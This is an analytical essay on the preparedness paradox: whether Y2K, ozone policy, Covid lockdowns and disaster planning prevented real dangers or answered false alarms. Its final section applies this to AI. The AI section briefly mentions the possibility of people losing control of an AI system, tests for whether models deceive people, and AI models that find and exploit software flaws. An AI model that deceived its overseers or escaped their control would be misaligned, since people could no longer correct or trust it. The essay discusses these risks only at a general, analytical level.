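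Anderson gave good reasons to think that the university could safely have done nothing, but he did not show that its suppliers could have, and this limitation affects the whole dispute. Manufacturers had already supplied patches for all the major equipment that needed them, such as scanners, and he excluded those machines when he looked for faults that could have been catastrophic.

### Did the prepared protect the unprepared?

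Anderson had noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while similar companies in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing. He wrote that they could not both be right, but they could have been if the first group's work made the second group's own repairs cheap or unnecessary.

There is good evidence that repairs became cheaper. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, experts in 1996 put the cost of repairing large business programs at $1 to $2 per line of code, and expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. But it fell to a few cents a line, because software companies developed tools that found and fixed the dates automatically. For an accounting program of 300,000 lines, the cost would have dropped from at least $300,000 to about $9,000. OMB told GAO that the new tools had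 ended the worry about a shortage of technicians.

Late starters could also look up which equipment models were faulty and go straight to them. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reported learning at a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000 that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that had caused the most concern in power, water and gas networks.

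Quiggin replies that if countries could share results so easily, the official account must be wrong that vast numbers of individual devices had to be checked. He is largely right about embedded chips. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy and let others do the work. That might have been sensible for Australia, but not every country could have done it, because someone had to write the tools and do the first tests.

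Cheap repairs would explain Italy's quiet New Year only if Italians made them, and the evidence that they did is weaker. Umpleby heard that when Italy's newly appointed coordinator telephoned the main utilities, they told him the problem had already been fixed. Umpleby writes that the explanation "seems to be" that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and important businesses without telling the government. He got this from people who had run the Y2K effort, but it is consistent with what he reports about other countries. When American embassies asked multinationals about local utilities in the autumn of 1999, the companies were not very worried, because they had been helping those utilities to prepare.

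Umpleby says that American and European organisations helped engineers in Russia and Ukraine to repair essential equipment, and that staff ran some power stations by hand. If these accounts are right, the countries that supposedly ignored the problem are a poor guide to what would have happened without repairs. But the accounts don't explain why so many small firms and schools had no trouble, since multinationals are unlikely to have repaired their systems.

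Another common reply is that the quiet countries had fewer computers to go wrong. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, since the fault was worst in old programs. The Cooperation Center's own figures give his objection some support. Its spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Since the gap remains after that adjustment, fewer computers can't be the main reason for it. The Center also pointed to later, cheaper repairs and to less visible costs in some countries, which are better explanations.

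Some operators set their clocks back to an earlier year. According to the Senate committee, most of the fixes outside the United States were of this kind, although it gave no count. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty overnight. These operators knew about the fault and kept it from doing harm, so they can't be counted as having done nothing. But their precautions were very cheap, at least in the short run. They help to explain why so little went wrong, and they support Quiggin's view that preparing for Y2K need not have cost so much.

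The last reply is that many more things broke than anyone admitted, and the evidence for this is strong for small faults. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In surveys before the date, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had heard of almost none of them. But a failed power grid is much harder to hide than a wrong invoice. Under-reporting means that small faults were common and that people could usually fix them before anyone else noticed, which is roughly what Quiggin had predicted.

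### What each side had at stake

Most of those who judged the effort had taken a side before January 1, 2000. The Senate committee had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, and its final report has a section on its own contributions. The Cooperation Center existed to lead the work. GAO had issued more than 160 reports and statements on Y2K. On the other side, Quiggin had published newspaper articles in 1999 arguing that the bug might never cause harm.

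Almost no neutral evaluations of the Y2K effort exist. Quiggin notes that Australia's effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits. The equivalent American report was about 30 pages and mostly described what officials had done.

Points that people conceded against their own side therefore seem to deserve extra weight. The Senate committee, which thought the spending justified, admitted that the forecasts for embedded chips had been far too high. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin still thinks the sceptics were right. But in a reply to readers, he agreed that for programmers in big organisations with critical systems, Y2K was "a big deal" and the repairs were a success.

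Anderson's account is the most persuasive because he changed his mind. He had warned about the bug publicly in 1997 and 1998, and had bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well partly because he thought there might be chaos. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he would bother to repair it.

### Large systems, embedded chips and small users

In large business systems the danger was real, and repairs removed most of it. An unrepaired program gets the deposit calculation above wrong every time. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most of them to health-care providers that had not upgraded their old software. The contractors sent the claims back, which was a nuisance but not a disaster.

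A fault in the systems that pay the claims would have been much worse. Anderson thought that small firms could go back to paper overnight, but in December 1999 he still worried about banks and stock markets. He knew of central systems there that were essential for trading and might fail in ways nobody could fix quickly.

It is hard to say how much worse things would have been without repairs, because nobody knows how many large organisations would have failed at the same time or how fast programmers would have fixed the systems in an emergency. The evidence supports the moderate warning that many banks, insurers and government offices would have been in serious trouble without repairs. That warning was probably a self-defeating prophecy. Koskinen's claim about the end of the world as we knew it goes far beyond the evidence.

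The warnings about embedded chips were mostly a false alarm. Very few chips were faulty, and the Cooperation Center concluded that "failures" in this equipment often gave managers wrong information rather than interrupting service. There were exceptions. Umpleby reports that the systems monitoring nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the new dates, and that without repairs operators would have had to shut the reactors down in winter.

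The money spent checking chips was not all wasted, though, because testing was how people learned that the danger was small. An engineer who believed in early 1999 that one chip in fifty would fail had good reason to test a power station. By the end of that year, she had much less reason to keep replacing equipment that had passed.

For most small firms, schools and households the warnings were also a false alarm, or close to one. The official American explanation for the lack of trouble among small businesses was that they had fixed their problems too quickly for anyone to hear about them. Quiggin reasonably takes this as an admission that fixing systems only after they failed had worked. But small users could ignore Y2K and come to little harm partly because their suppliers had made repairs. Some shops charged their customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash,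 a program for taking card payments.

### Why people remember a hoax

On 1 January 2000, officials said their programmes had worked even better than expected, and sceptics said they had been right all along. Over the next few months, governments closed programmes they had planned to run for years, and opinion moved towards the sceptics.

The survey evidence is slight. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, a working-paper version of his later article, cites a survey by the publisher CMP Media in which 63 per cent of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers said Y2K was mostly hype. He gives no separate figures for the two groups, so the result isn't a good measure of public opinion. He also looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom in equipment sales and the slump that followed. He counted the two kinds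 together, so we can't tell how many stories dismissed the danger.

People heard more about the danger than about the repairs, which probably helped spread the idea that Y2K was a hoax. Programmers worked out of sight, and companies had no reason to advertise faults they had fixed. By November 1999 the US government had good reason to expect very few serious disruptions anywhere, but most people never heard this. When Umpleby and his colleagues at the conference discussed why, the answer from the press was that "Good news is no news". Similarly, Anderson's warnings in 1997 and 1998 got massive coverage, but journalists found his later reassurance boring.

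Officials who offered reassurance were hard to believe because they had also said they wanted to prevent a panic. As a result, many people went into the new year remembering the frightening forecasts of 1998 rather than the milder ones of late 1999. When almost nothing happened, it looked to them as if the experts had been wrong, although many experts had by then come to expect few problems.

The preparedness paradox only partly explains why people remember Y2K as a false alarm. It probably explains why some say the banks were never in danger, since repairs to the banks' systems did prevent failures, but microwave ovens really were never in danger. In his reply to readers, Quiggin wrote that Y2K really was a hoax from the viewpoint of a small business owner who had been told to pay an instant expert or risk ruin. The programmers who disagreed with him had found real faults in the large systems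 they worked on, including those of pathology laboratories.

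## How can successful prevention be told from a false alarm?

When people take good precautions and no disaster follows, we learn very little about whether the danger was real. We need other evidence, such as tests from before the repairs or what happened to people who took no precautions. This evidence is very good for the ozone layer. For Covid-19, there is good evidence that the danger was real but much poorer evidence of how many lives the lockdowns saved.

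### How much a quiet outcome shows

Imagine 200 towns that have each taken precautions against some threat. In 100 of them the threat is real, and the precautions prevent harm in 95. In the other 100 there is no threat, so no harm occurs. That makes 195 unharmed towns, of which 95, or 49 per cent, faced a real threat. Someone who began with even odds that the threat to her own town was real should therefore lower her estimate from 50 per cent to 49 when no harm occurs.

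Towns that took no precautions provide better evidence. If a real threat would have left such a town quiet only 30 per cent of the time, then 30 of the 100 threatened towns stay quiet, along with all 100 of the others. A quiet outcome lowers the estimated probability that the threat was real from 50 per cent to 23 per cent. But towns that took no precautions may have benefited from those taken elsewhere, as Italy may have done with Y2K. If a real threat would therefore have left such a town quiet 80 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 44 per cent.

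The table compares these results with other kinds of evidence. Each row starts from even odds, and all the figures are invented for illustration.

| What people observe | How often, if the threat is real | How often, if it is not | New estimate that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treated group stays quiet | 95% | 100% | 49% |
| An untreated group stays quiet, without spillovers | 30% | 100% | 23% |
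| An untreated group stays quiet, with spillovers | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| An unrepaired system fails a test | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| An unrepaired system passes the test | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| Harm comes where precautions were thin | 40% | 5% | 89% |

The new estimate depends on the ratio between the two middle columns, which is Kopec's likelihood ratio. For a quiet treated group the ratio is 0.95, which is so close to 1 that the observation barely changes the estimate. If the threat returned every year with independent outcomes, it would take 14 quiet years to lower the estimate to one third.

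People who disagree about the precautions will draw different conclusions when no catastrophe occurs. Someone who thinks the precautions were useless, and that a real threat would have passed without catastrophe only 30 per cent of the time with or without them, should lower their estimate that the threat was real from 50 to 23 per cent. Someone who trusts the precautions should stay near 50. Both are reasoning correctly, so to resolve their disagreement they would have to find out whether the precautions work, because more argument about the outcome won't settle it.

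### Evidence that does discriminate

Four kinds of evidence can separate a prevented disaster from a false alarm, though each can mislead.

1. Tests made before the repair show directly what an untreated system does. A programmer can set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether the payroll runs. The systems tested need to be typical, because engineers who test only the oldest machines will find too many faults.
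2. Untreated groups show what happens without precautions, provided that they faced the same danger and that nobody else's precautions protected them.
3. Partial failures are cases where some harm came through. They count for most when the harm was worst in the places that prepared least. The precautions can cause failures too, as a software update did to Milwaukee's telephone directory, and those are no evidence of the original danger.
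4. A mechanism known independently lets us work out what would have happened from facts we can check elsewhere. An engineer who knows the strength of the concrete and the weight of the water can calculate whether an old dam would have held.

Knowledge of the mechanism mostly affects how confident we are in the danger before anyone acts. If the physics justified 95 per cent confidence beforehand, that confidence stays at about 95 per cent when good precautions are taken and no disaster follows. This is why, after the engineer had deflected Harel's asteroid, nobody would doubt that it had been dangerous.

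### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments later stopped most CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. The ozone layer thinned but did not collapse. Because every country shares one atmosphere, researchers could not compare this outcome with one in which production had continued.

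Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated what they called the "world avoided", in which nobody had regulated CFCs and similar gases. They assumed that production of these gases had grown by 3 per cent a year, which multiplies it more than tenfold in 80 years. Their model combined the chemistry of the atmosphere with its winds and its absorption of sunlight.

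In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, but scientists could check the most important ones against the real world. As Newman and colleagues note, laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere had firmly established that CFCs destroy ozone. Some of the harm had also occurred before the treaty. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The simulated collapse over the tropics came from the same type of chemical reaction that makes the Antarctic hole.

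Richard Stolarski, a co-author who had worked on ozone chemistry since the 1970s, had not expected the drop over the tropics. He cautioned that the exact quantities might be wrong, though he thought the basic results were clear. He also told NASA Earth Observatory that the Montreal Protocol had worked better than he expected.

The simulation's weakest assumption is that countries would not have limited CFCs without the treaty. The United States had banned them from most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and other countries might also have made cuts if the negotiations had failed. So the simulation is strong evidence that unlimited CFCs would have been disastrous, but it doesn't show how much the treaty did to prevent that.

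### Imperial College and Covid-19

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published projections of deaths from Covid-19 under different policies. The team projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour, a scenario it called unlikely. It estimated that measures such as isolating the sick and keeping older people away from others might halve the deaths, and that stricter measures could cut them much further. Britain locked down a week later.

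The unmitigated figure was a conditional forecast that anyone could roughly check. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, that about 81 per cent of the population would eventually catch the virus, and that 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. For 65 million people, that gives about 474,000 deaths, close to the result of the team's much more detailed model.

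Many people nonetheless read 510,000 as an unconditional prediction that had failed. The confusion began almost immediately, after Ferguson told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with the lockdown in place. Some commentators announced that he had retreated from 510,000, although the two figures described different policies. The lower figure turned out to be wrong, since Britain did lock down and had still recorded more than 40,000 deaths by early June.

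There is plenty of evidence that the danger from COVID-19 was real. Doctors could count how many infected people died, and it was easy to find places where prevention had partly failed. In the Italian province of Bergamo, where the virus spread widely before anyone tried to stop it, more than five times the usual number of people died in March 2020.

An untreated group is much harder to find. Even Sweden, which sceptics often pointed to, was not one. It kept most shops, restaurants and primary schools open, but its government banned large gatherings and moved universities online, and many Swedes stayed at home without an order. Around 10,000 Swedes died of Covid-19 in 2020, compared with about 80,000 at the rate of Imperial's unmitigated scenario for Britain. Even so, Sweden's death rate from Covid-19 that year was many times Norway's.

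Sweden's experience therefore suggests that a country could avoid the worst without a strict lockdown, but not that the virus was mild. It also shows that a lockdown should be compared with what people would have done without government orders, rather than with the unmitigated scenario, because frightened people would have avoided one another anyway. The British lockdown therefore can't be credited with the whole difference between 510,000 deaths and the actual toll. Concluding from that difference that the virus was never dangerous would be an example of the preparedness paradox.

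### Do voters reward prevention?

People rarely have the evidence to make these comparisons, and it is hard to observe how they judge prevention without it, so some researchers have studied what they reward instead. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. It followed the same counties over time and controlled for national swings, disaster damage and each county's previous vote.

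Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 prevented about $7 of damage over the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

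The $15 is an average over the projects that the government chose. If officials picked the most urgent ones, the next project would have been worth less. Even so, it could have been worth much less than $15 and still exceeded its $1 cost.

It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because they thought the danger was unreal. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may be unable to see how bad a disaster would have been without the precautions, but they did not test this. They found better support for a different explanation, that voters rewarded relief only when it went straight to individuals and not when it paid for public work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would have rewarded preparedness money paid directly to them. The study also measured votes rather than beliefs, so we can't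 learn from it what anyone thought about the risk of floods.

Voters do not always ignore preparedness. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area. People there credited the programme with limiting the damage.

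A policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Healy and Malhotra do. It draws on a 2022 paper by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor and argues that legislators underestimate how much voters care about preparing for disasters. These findings could both be true, since voters may value preparedness when someone brings it to their attention, as Project Impact did, but hear little about it in an ordinary election.

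Attention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, so the true fall was probably smaller, but it came when the new levees had hardly been tested.

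### Near misses and cries of wolf

Experiments on near misses give more direct evidence about beliefs. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two studies. In the first, people who had read about earlier near misses were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Information about near misses again had a strong effect, making people less cautious.

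The second study matters because escaping damage can be a good reason to feel safer. Someone whose house has stayed dry through five hurricanes has some evidence that it can withstand them. But if the experimenter has already stated the chance of damage, an earlier escape due to luck adds no information about the risk. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people mistake good fortune for resilience.

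The effect of a near miss depends on what it looked like. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read nothing about the past. A near miss with conspicuous signs of harm did not have this effect. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk, which suggests that they had come to expect better luck. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

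These participants were reacting to imaginary situations, and people don't always behave the same way in real evacuations. In an article about her research, Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home to escape Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards, the needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again.

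A near miss also differs from successful prevention because luck, rather than precautions, averts the harm. The experiments are still relevant to prevention because a well-protected town looks much like a lucky one, since neither has any damage. If people treat the absence of damage as proof of safety even when they know that luck was responsible, they may well do the same when a spillway they seldom think about prevented the damage, though these experiments didn't test that.

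False alarms are easier to identify with tornado warnings, because a warning cannot stop a tornado. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of local warnings that proved false. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio, a measure of how much it varied between areas, increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent, depending on how they defined the area and the period.

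Repeated false alarms may raise casualties by leading people to stop taking shelter. But casualty figures don't measure what people believed, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons, even though the model controlled for some of them. Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people responded to a warning, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been. People also disagreed widely about what counted as a false alarm. For instance, someone may consider a warning a false alarm if the tornado missed their house, even if it hit the next town.

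Other surveys, of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, found weaker evidence that false alarms make the public complacent, so the evidence for a cry-wolf effect is mixed. But if the effect is as large as Simmons and Sutter found, mistaking successful prevention for a false alarm could be deadly, because a town that does so may respond to the next warning as slowly as if the first had been false.

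### When nobody survives to keep the record

People can study the ruins of a flooded town, but nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed every human being. Anyone who looks back on human history will therefore find that humanity has survived. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that a past without such catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, at least for dangers that could cause extinction.

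Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the argument with a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose 1,000 planets like ours each have a 50 per cent chance of such an eruption in a certain period, and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of those and on the 500 that had none. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 per cent. Ćirković and colleagues say that the true probability is therefore 5.5 times what a survivor would estimate.

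The factor grows as eruptions become deadlier. If no one can survive an eruption, every planet that still has people will have no eruptions in its record, however dangerous its volcanoes are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should put no confidence in estimates based on history of how likely an event is if it would certainly wipe us out. The same reasoning would apply to a neglected extinction risk of any kind, because no one would survive to record the cases where neglect was fatal.

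The main objection is that survival is evidence of safety. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. Suppose every eruption is fatal on two planets, and the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 per cent on the dangerous planet and 1 per cent on the safe one. Anyone alive on either planet after ten periods would see a record with no eruptions. But the chance of surviving that long is only 1 in 1,024 on the dangerous planet, compared with 90 per cent on the safe one. If we have survived ten periods and don't know which planet we are on, we have excellent reason to think it is the safe one.

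To show that the survivor's position makes no difference, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived whatever happened to Earth. Jill could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so when she learns that none has, she can treat this as ordinary evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history, so he should draw the same conclusion.

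The factor of 5.5 answers a different question from the one a geologist asks. It tells us how far the record will fall short if we already know the true chance of an eruption and know that everyone survived. The geologist knows the record and wants to estimate the chance. Suppose she finds eruptions in k of the last n periods, none of them fatal. If an eruption has probability p in each period and people survive it with probability q, the probability of any particular record of this kind is

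pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The survival term, qᵏ, does not contain p, so it doesn't affect which value of p best fits the record. That value is k/n, the frequency she observed, as it would be for heads in a series of coin tosses. Survivors tend to have quiet records, but planets with few eruptions also tend to have more survivors, and the two effects cancel out.

Thomas's argument assumes that our beliefs should match the known chances even when the event in question affects how many people ever exist, which he expects others to dispute. Someone who takes our existence for granted before looking at any other evidence will not count survival as evidence of safety, so for her the anthropic shadow remains. Thomas's view seems better, because we know that we exist and have no good reason to exclude this from our evidence.

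Even if he is right, a quiet past is reassuring only about dangers that were present for most of it. Asteroids have threatened life for billions of years, but nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. If a danger had a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, civilisation would still have about a 45 per cent chance of surviving for eighty years.

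## Does the Y2K experience carry over to AI?

In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, a September column for the conservative website Hot Air, Strom (2026) put warnings about AI in the same class as Y2K. He wrote that there was circumstantial evidence, but no direct proof, that someone had planned the panic and staged the incidents that set it off. A cybersecurity director drew almost the opposite lesson that month in TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, arguing that much of the feared Y2K disruption probably never happened because organisations had prepared for it, and that warnings about AI may one day look hysterical for the same reason.

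Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but thinks that fear of it set off a spending frenzy and that companies are now making money from fear of AI. In November, Smith (2026) also compared the two scares in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, a column about modernising safely.

Y2K was a real danger in large business systems and mostly a false alarm in embedded chips, so calling AI "the new Y2K" supports neither side until we know which part of Y2K AI resembles. The comparison works fairly well for the worry that AI will help attackers break into software, but badly for the fear that people will lose control of an AI system altogether.

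### Feature by feature

*Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) compares the worry about software to Y2K. AI systems that write code have also become good at finding security flaws in it, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades in software considered very secure. Organisations everywhere may have to update their systems at once, as they did for Y2K. But Dash writes that this time nobody knows which systems are affected or when the deadline is.

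| Feature | Y2K | Software flaws that AI can find | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | Two-digit years, which programmers understood | Programming errors, in places nobody has fully mapped | A disputed mechanism |
| The date | 1 January 2000, with some faults earlier | None; it depends on when attackers get capable models | None |
| The repair | Slow and dull, but known | A patch for each flaw, once someone has found it | No method that experts agree would work, apart from not building the system |
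| Who gains from leaving it alone | Almost nobody | Attackers | Developers, who profit from the abilities that create the danger |
| Repair after a failure | Usually possible within days | Often possible, though stolen data stays stolen | Perhaps impossible |

An organisation could easily test what Y2K would break by setting its computers' clocks forward, but no equivalent test exists for an AI catastrophe. Researchers can test whether a model finds security flaws or deceives people in a contrived situation. But the warnings are about systems more capable than any they can test, and people disagree about how well the behaviour of weaker systems predicts that of stronger ones. The lack of a test is not evidence of safety, but it gives us less reason to be confident in the danger from AI than programmers had to be confident in the danger from Y2K.

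A sceptic could compare AI catastrophe to the embedded chips. Experts also feared those chips without understanding them, until engineers tested them and found that very few were faulty. This seems a fair use of the analogy, and better than saying that Y2K as a whole was a hoax. But it depends on the tests, which engineers were able to finish before the date arrived.

The lack of a date makes AI warnings harder to act on and harder to refute. In the blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) complains that AI risk is always "five years away". In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say that his forecast has failed until 2043. Believers may also find excuses for a failed forecast. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, many of whom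 worry about AI, describes how they could respond to disappointing AI progress by saying that it was on course until safety measures held it back. The preparedness paradox makes this excuse sound plausible, which is a good reason to ask for evidence about the particular measures.

The lack of a known fix for AI matters more than the lack of a known date. A warning defeats itself only if people respond with something that works. With Y2K, managers had about three years to budget for a job their programmers knew how to do. Researchers have proposed many ways to control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), but they do not agree that any of them would work. If someone builds one with today's methods and nothing terrible happens, luck or a false alarm is a more likely explanation than a successful fix. If governments instead prevent anyone from building one, the precaution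 would certainly have worked, but people would again argue about whether it was necessary.

The people involved also have different incentives in the two cases. Bryan points out that nobody wanted two-digit dates to break banking software, whereas millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful. Quiggin thought managers overspent on Y2K because they feared being blamed for waiting. But an AI company that delays a product loses customers to its rivals, so its managers have a motive to take too few precautions. Bryan also sees a motive to exaggerate the danger, because a company can sell both fear of superintelligence and superintelligence itself, while the Y2K consultants ran out of work in 2000.

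Quiggin's policy of "fix on failure" works only if people survive the failure and can fix what went wrong. Kind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines a civilisation that spends nothing on deflecting asteroids. It will judge this policy a success every year until an asteroid destroys it.

Part of the analogy holds despite these differences. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, thinks the interesting lesson of Y2K is about dependence. American data standards allowed two-digit years, and the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about them in 1971. By the 1990s power grids, telephone networks and banks relied on programs with two-digit years, so even people who never used a computer depended on them. Loeb sees banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry now adopting AI for the same reasons, cost and efficiency. His warning doesn't depend on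 a theory of superintelligence, and people could repair the failures he has in mind, at some expense.

### GPT-2

Since at least 2019, AI developers have taken precautions against dangers they themselves warned about. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk, so it withheld the full version and published a much smaller one. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the full version, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

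In May OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 per cent of the size of the full model, the next was about a quarter, and a larger one followed while selected research institutions studied the full model. Solaiman and fourteen colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report for OpenAI, that the gaps between releases gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

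According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article on that report, OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2 could write text that was as credible as *New York Times* articles and very hard to detect. But OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had published, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It released the full model in November 2019, and no obvious wave of abuse followed.

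We can separate prevention from exaggeration better here than with Y2K, because OpenAI removed the precaution and people could see what happened. If the staged release had been preventing a surge of fake writing, the surge should have come after November. The five replications point the same way, although some of those groups also staged their releases. Abuse that nobody detected would not appear in this record, and the nine months may have helped researchers prepare. Still, the fear that this model would do serious harm was probably a false alarm. The ability that worried OpenAI was real, and later models have had much more of it, so the wider warning about machine-written text may just have come early.

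### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the many national elections of 2024, officials and researchers warned that deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or speech made with AI) could mislead voters on a large scale. In January, an automated call imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The US communications regulator responded by declaring that existing law already banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls. In February, twenty technology companies promised at a conference in Munich to help detect and label deceptive AI content about elections.

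The feared surge of AI misinformation in the 2024 elections did not happen. In December 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. It also said its image generator had refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of the main American candidates and President Biden in the month before the US election.

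The refusals are weak evidence of prevention, because nobody knows how many of those requests came from people who wanted to deceive anyone, and other image generators had fewer restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) provide better evidence in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found that half of the 78 deepfakes were made without intent to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. A campaign could always mislead voters by editing a photograph or hiring an impersonator. If these methods remained available, blocking AI images can't have been the main thing that protected the elections.

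The warning about 2024 was probably exaggerated, at least about the threat deepfakes posed to national election results. The New Hampshire call was a partial failure that shows some danger, and the regulator's quick response may have discouraged imitators. We can't measure that effect because we have no comparable country that went without precautions against deepfakes.

### Models that can hack

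In *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (April 2026), Mogull discussed Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, and warned of a "Vulnpocalypse", the point at which AI can find unknown flaws and write programs to exploit them faster than people can patch them. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges in *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* that AI also speeds up writing patches, but it expects attackers to gain more because the people who run computer systems still have to install the patches.

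Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from general sale and, Dash reports, let large software companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple try it on their own products, expecting them to find widespread flaws. In April, shortly after its developers began evaluating Mythos, Firefox fixed 423 vulnerabilities, about fifteen times as many as a year earlier. In May Google began releasing a Chrome update with 127 security fixes, compared with 30 the month before. OpenAI later took a similar precaution with its GPT-6 Astra model, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

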